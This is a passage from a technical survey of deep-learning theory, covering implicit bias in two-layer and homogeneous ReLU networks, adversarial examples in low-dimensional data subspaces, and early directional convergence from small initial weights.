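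These theorems concern classifiers that Min and Vidal construct by hand. In their 2024 paper, they conjecture that gradient flow from small random weights finds the shared classifier for ReLU, and the separate one when p is at least 3 but not too large. They support this with partial analysis and experiments. On real data sets, their activation made shallow networks much more robust than ReLU did. Smorodinsky and colleagues credit Min and Vidal with a proof for gradient flow, but the 2024 paper does not contain the full proof.

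### Weak spots that training leaves behind

A network can also be fragile because it has not been trained for long enough. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider data that lie exactly in a subspace of the input space, leaving ℓ of the d directions unused. They train only the first layer of a ReLU network. Each neuron's gradient is a combination of training inputs, so the neuron's weights keep their random initial values in the unused directions. Because of those values, changing an input in these directions can change the predicted class, even though it brings the input no closer to the other class.

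For a width m that is small enough compared with ℓ, they prove that a change of length at most

8√2 |f(x)| (m/r) √(d/ℓ)

flips the prediction with high probability. Here r is the number of neurons that are active on x and push against the predicted label. When ℓ is half of d and r is a quarter of m, the bound is 64|f(x)|. For an output of 1 and an input of length √d, that is less than a tenth of the input's length only if d exceeds about 400,000. The theorem is therefore most informative in very high dimensions, though it needs no further assumptions about the training data.

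Real images fit the assumption only roughly. On MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and on CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 do.

This weakness disappears in the limit. The weight components inside the data's subspace grow without bound while those outside it stay fixed, so the limiting direction lies within the subspace. But the weakness fades slowly, because the length of the change in the theorem is proportional to |f(x)|, which grows only logarithmically late in training. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights, or a large enough penalty on the norm, are more practical remedies.

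### Early convergence from small weights

Small initial weights also change how training begins. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the direction of the weights can settle once before the network has fitted anything. They start training from δθ_0, where θ_0 is a fixed unit vector and δ is small. All outputs are then close to zero, so under the logistic loss every example has nearly the same weight in the gradient. The network therefore approximately follows gradient ascent on the neural correlation function,

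C(θ) = y_1 f(θ; x_1) + … + y_n f(θ; x_n),

which measures how well the outputs agree with the labels. The square loss leads to the same function.

If δ is small enough, then at some finite time the weights either point nearly along a KKT direction for maximising C on the unit sphere or are much smaller than they were at the start.

| | Early phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the weights | Close to zero | Grows without bound |
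| Examples that matter | All, almost equally | Those with the smallest q_i |
| Quantity that the direction tends to increase | Sum of the q_i | Smallest q_i |
| Convergence | Approximate, at a finite time | To a limit, as time goes to infinity |

This theorem covers networks of order 2, including two-layer ReLU networks and deeper ReLU networks in which training changes exactly two layers. For ReLU, it also assumes that gradient ascent on C has a unique path from θ_0, because kinks can allow several paths.

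Kumar and Haupt illustrate the effect with 20 squared-ReLU neurons whose initial weights have a standard deviation of 10^(−5). Over 50,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss hardly changed and the weights stayed small, but the neurons' weight vectors turned towards a few fixed directions.

### How the early phase can decide the limit

Lyu and colleagues' proof for symmetric data shows how the early phase can determine the final direction. Let g be a positive multiple of the sum of the vectors y_i x_i. While the weights are small, each neuron follows approximately

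du/dt = a g and da/dt = u·g.

The combination in which u points along g and a = ‖u‖ and its negative both grow exponentially, and all other components become negligible by comparison. Each neuron therefore ends up pointing along g with a positive output weight or along −g with a negative one.

From then on, the network behaves like one with two neurons, unless all the neurons have joined the same group. This happens with probability 2^(−(m−1)), the failure probability in the theorem. Lyu and colleagues prove that the two-neuron network converges to the max-margin classifier. The wide network stays close to the two-neuron network only over bounded periods of training, so they also use their theorem that locally optimal directions attract nearby ones.

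For perpendicular clusters, the early phase favours the same arrangement as the norm count. With ReLU and a class of 50 clusters, a neuron along the class average contributes about seven times as much to C as a neuron of equal norm along a single centre. With Min and Vidal's activation, the two contribute equally at p = 2, and the single-centre neuron contributes about seven times as much at p = 3. This is consistent with their conjecture about which classifier gradient flow finds.

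The starting weights matter less in both of Frei and colleagues' settings, where every KKT point has low test error, so the early phase can't change that conclusion. In general, no theorem covers the period between the early phase and the fitting of the data. Kumar and Haupt cite experiments in which larger initial weights significantly reduced the performance of deep convolutional networks, so their scale probably matters in practice too.

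For homogeneity orders L above 2, *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* proves a similar result about early training. Weights of size δ move at a speed of order δ^(L−1), so changing their direction takes time of order 1/δ^(L−2). With δ = 0.01, 1/δ^(L−2) is 100 for L = 3 and a million for L = 5.

The theorem covers linear networks with three or more layers and deep networks with activations such as squared ReLU. It does not cover ordinary ReLU networks with three or more trained layers, because it requires the gradient of the output to be locally Lipschitz. In the paper's experiments, the hidden weight matrices approached rank one, so all neurons in a layer responded to the same combination of inputs. The paper gives conditions under which such rank-one directions are KKT points of the correlation problem. Its convergence theorem describes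 training only while the weights are still near zero, so it does not determine the late-phase limit or the test error.
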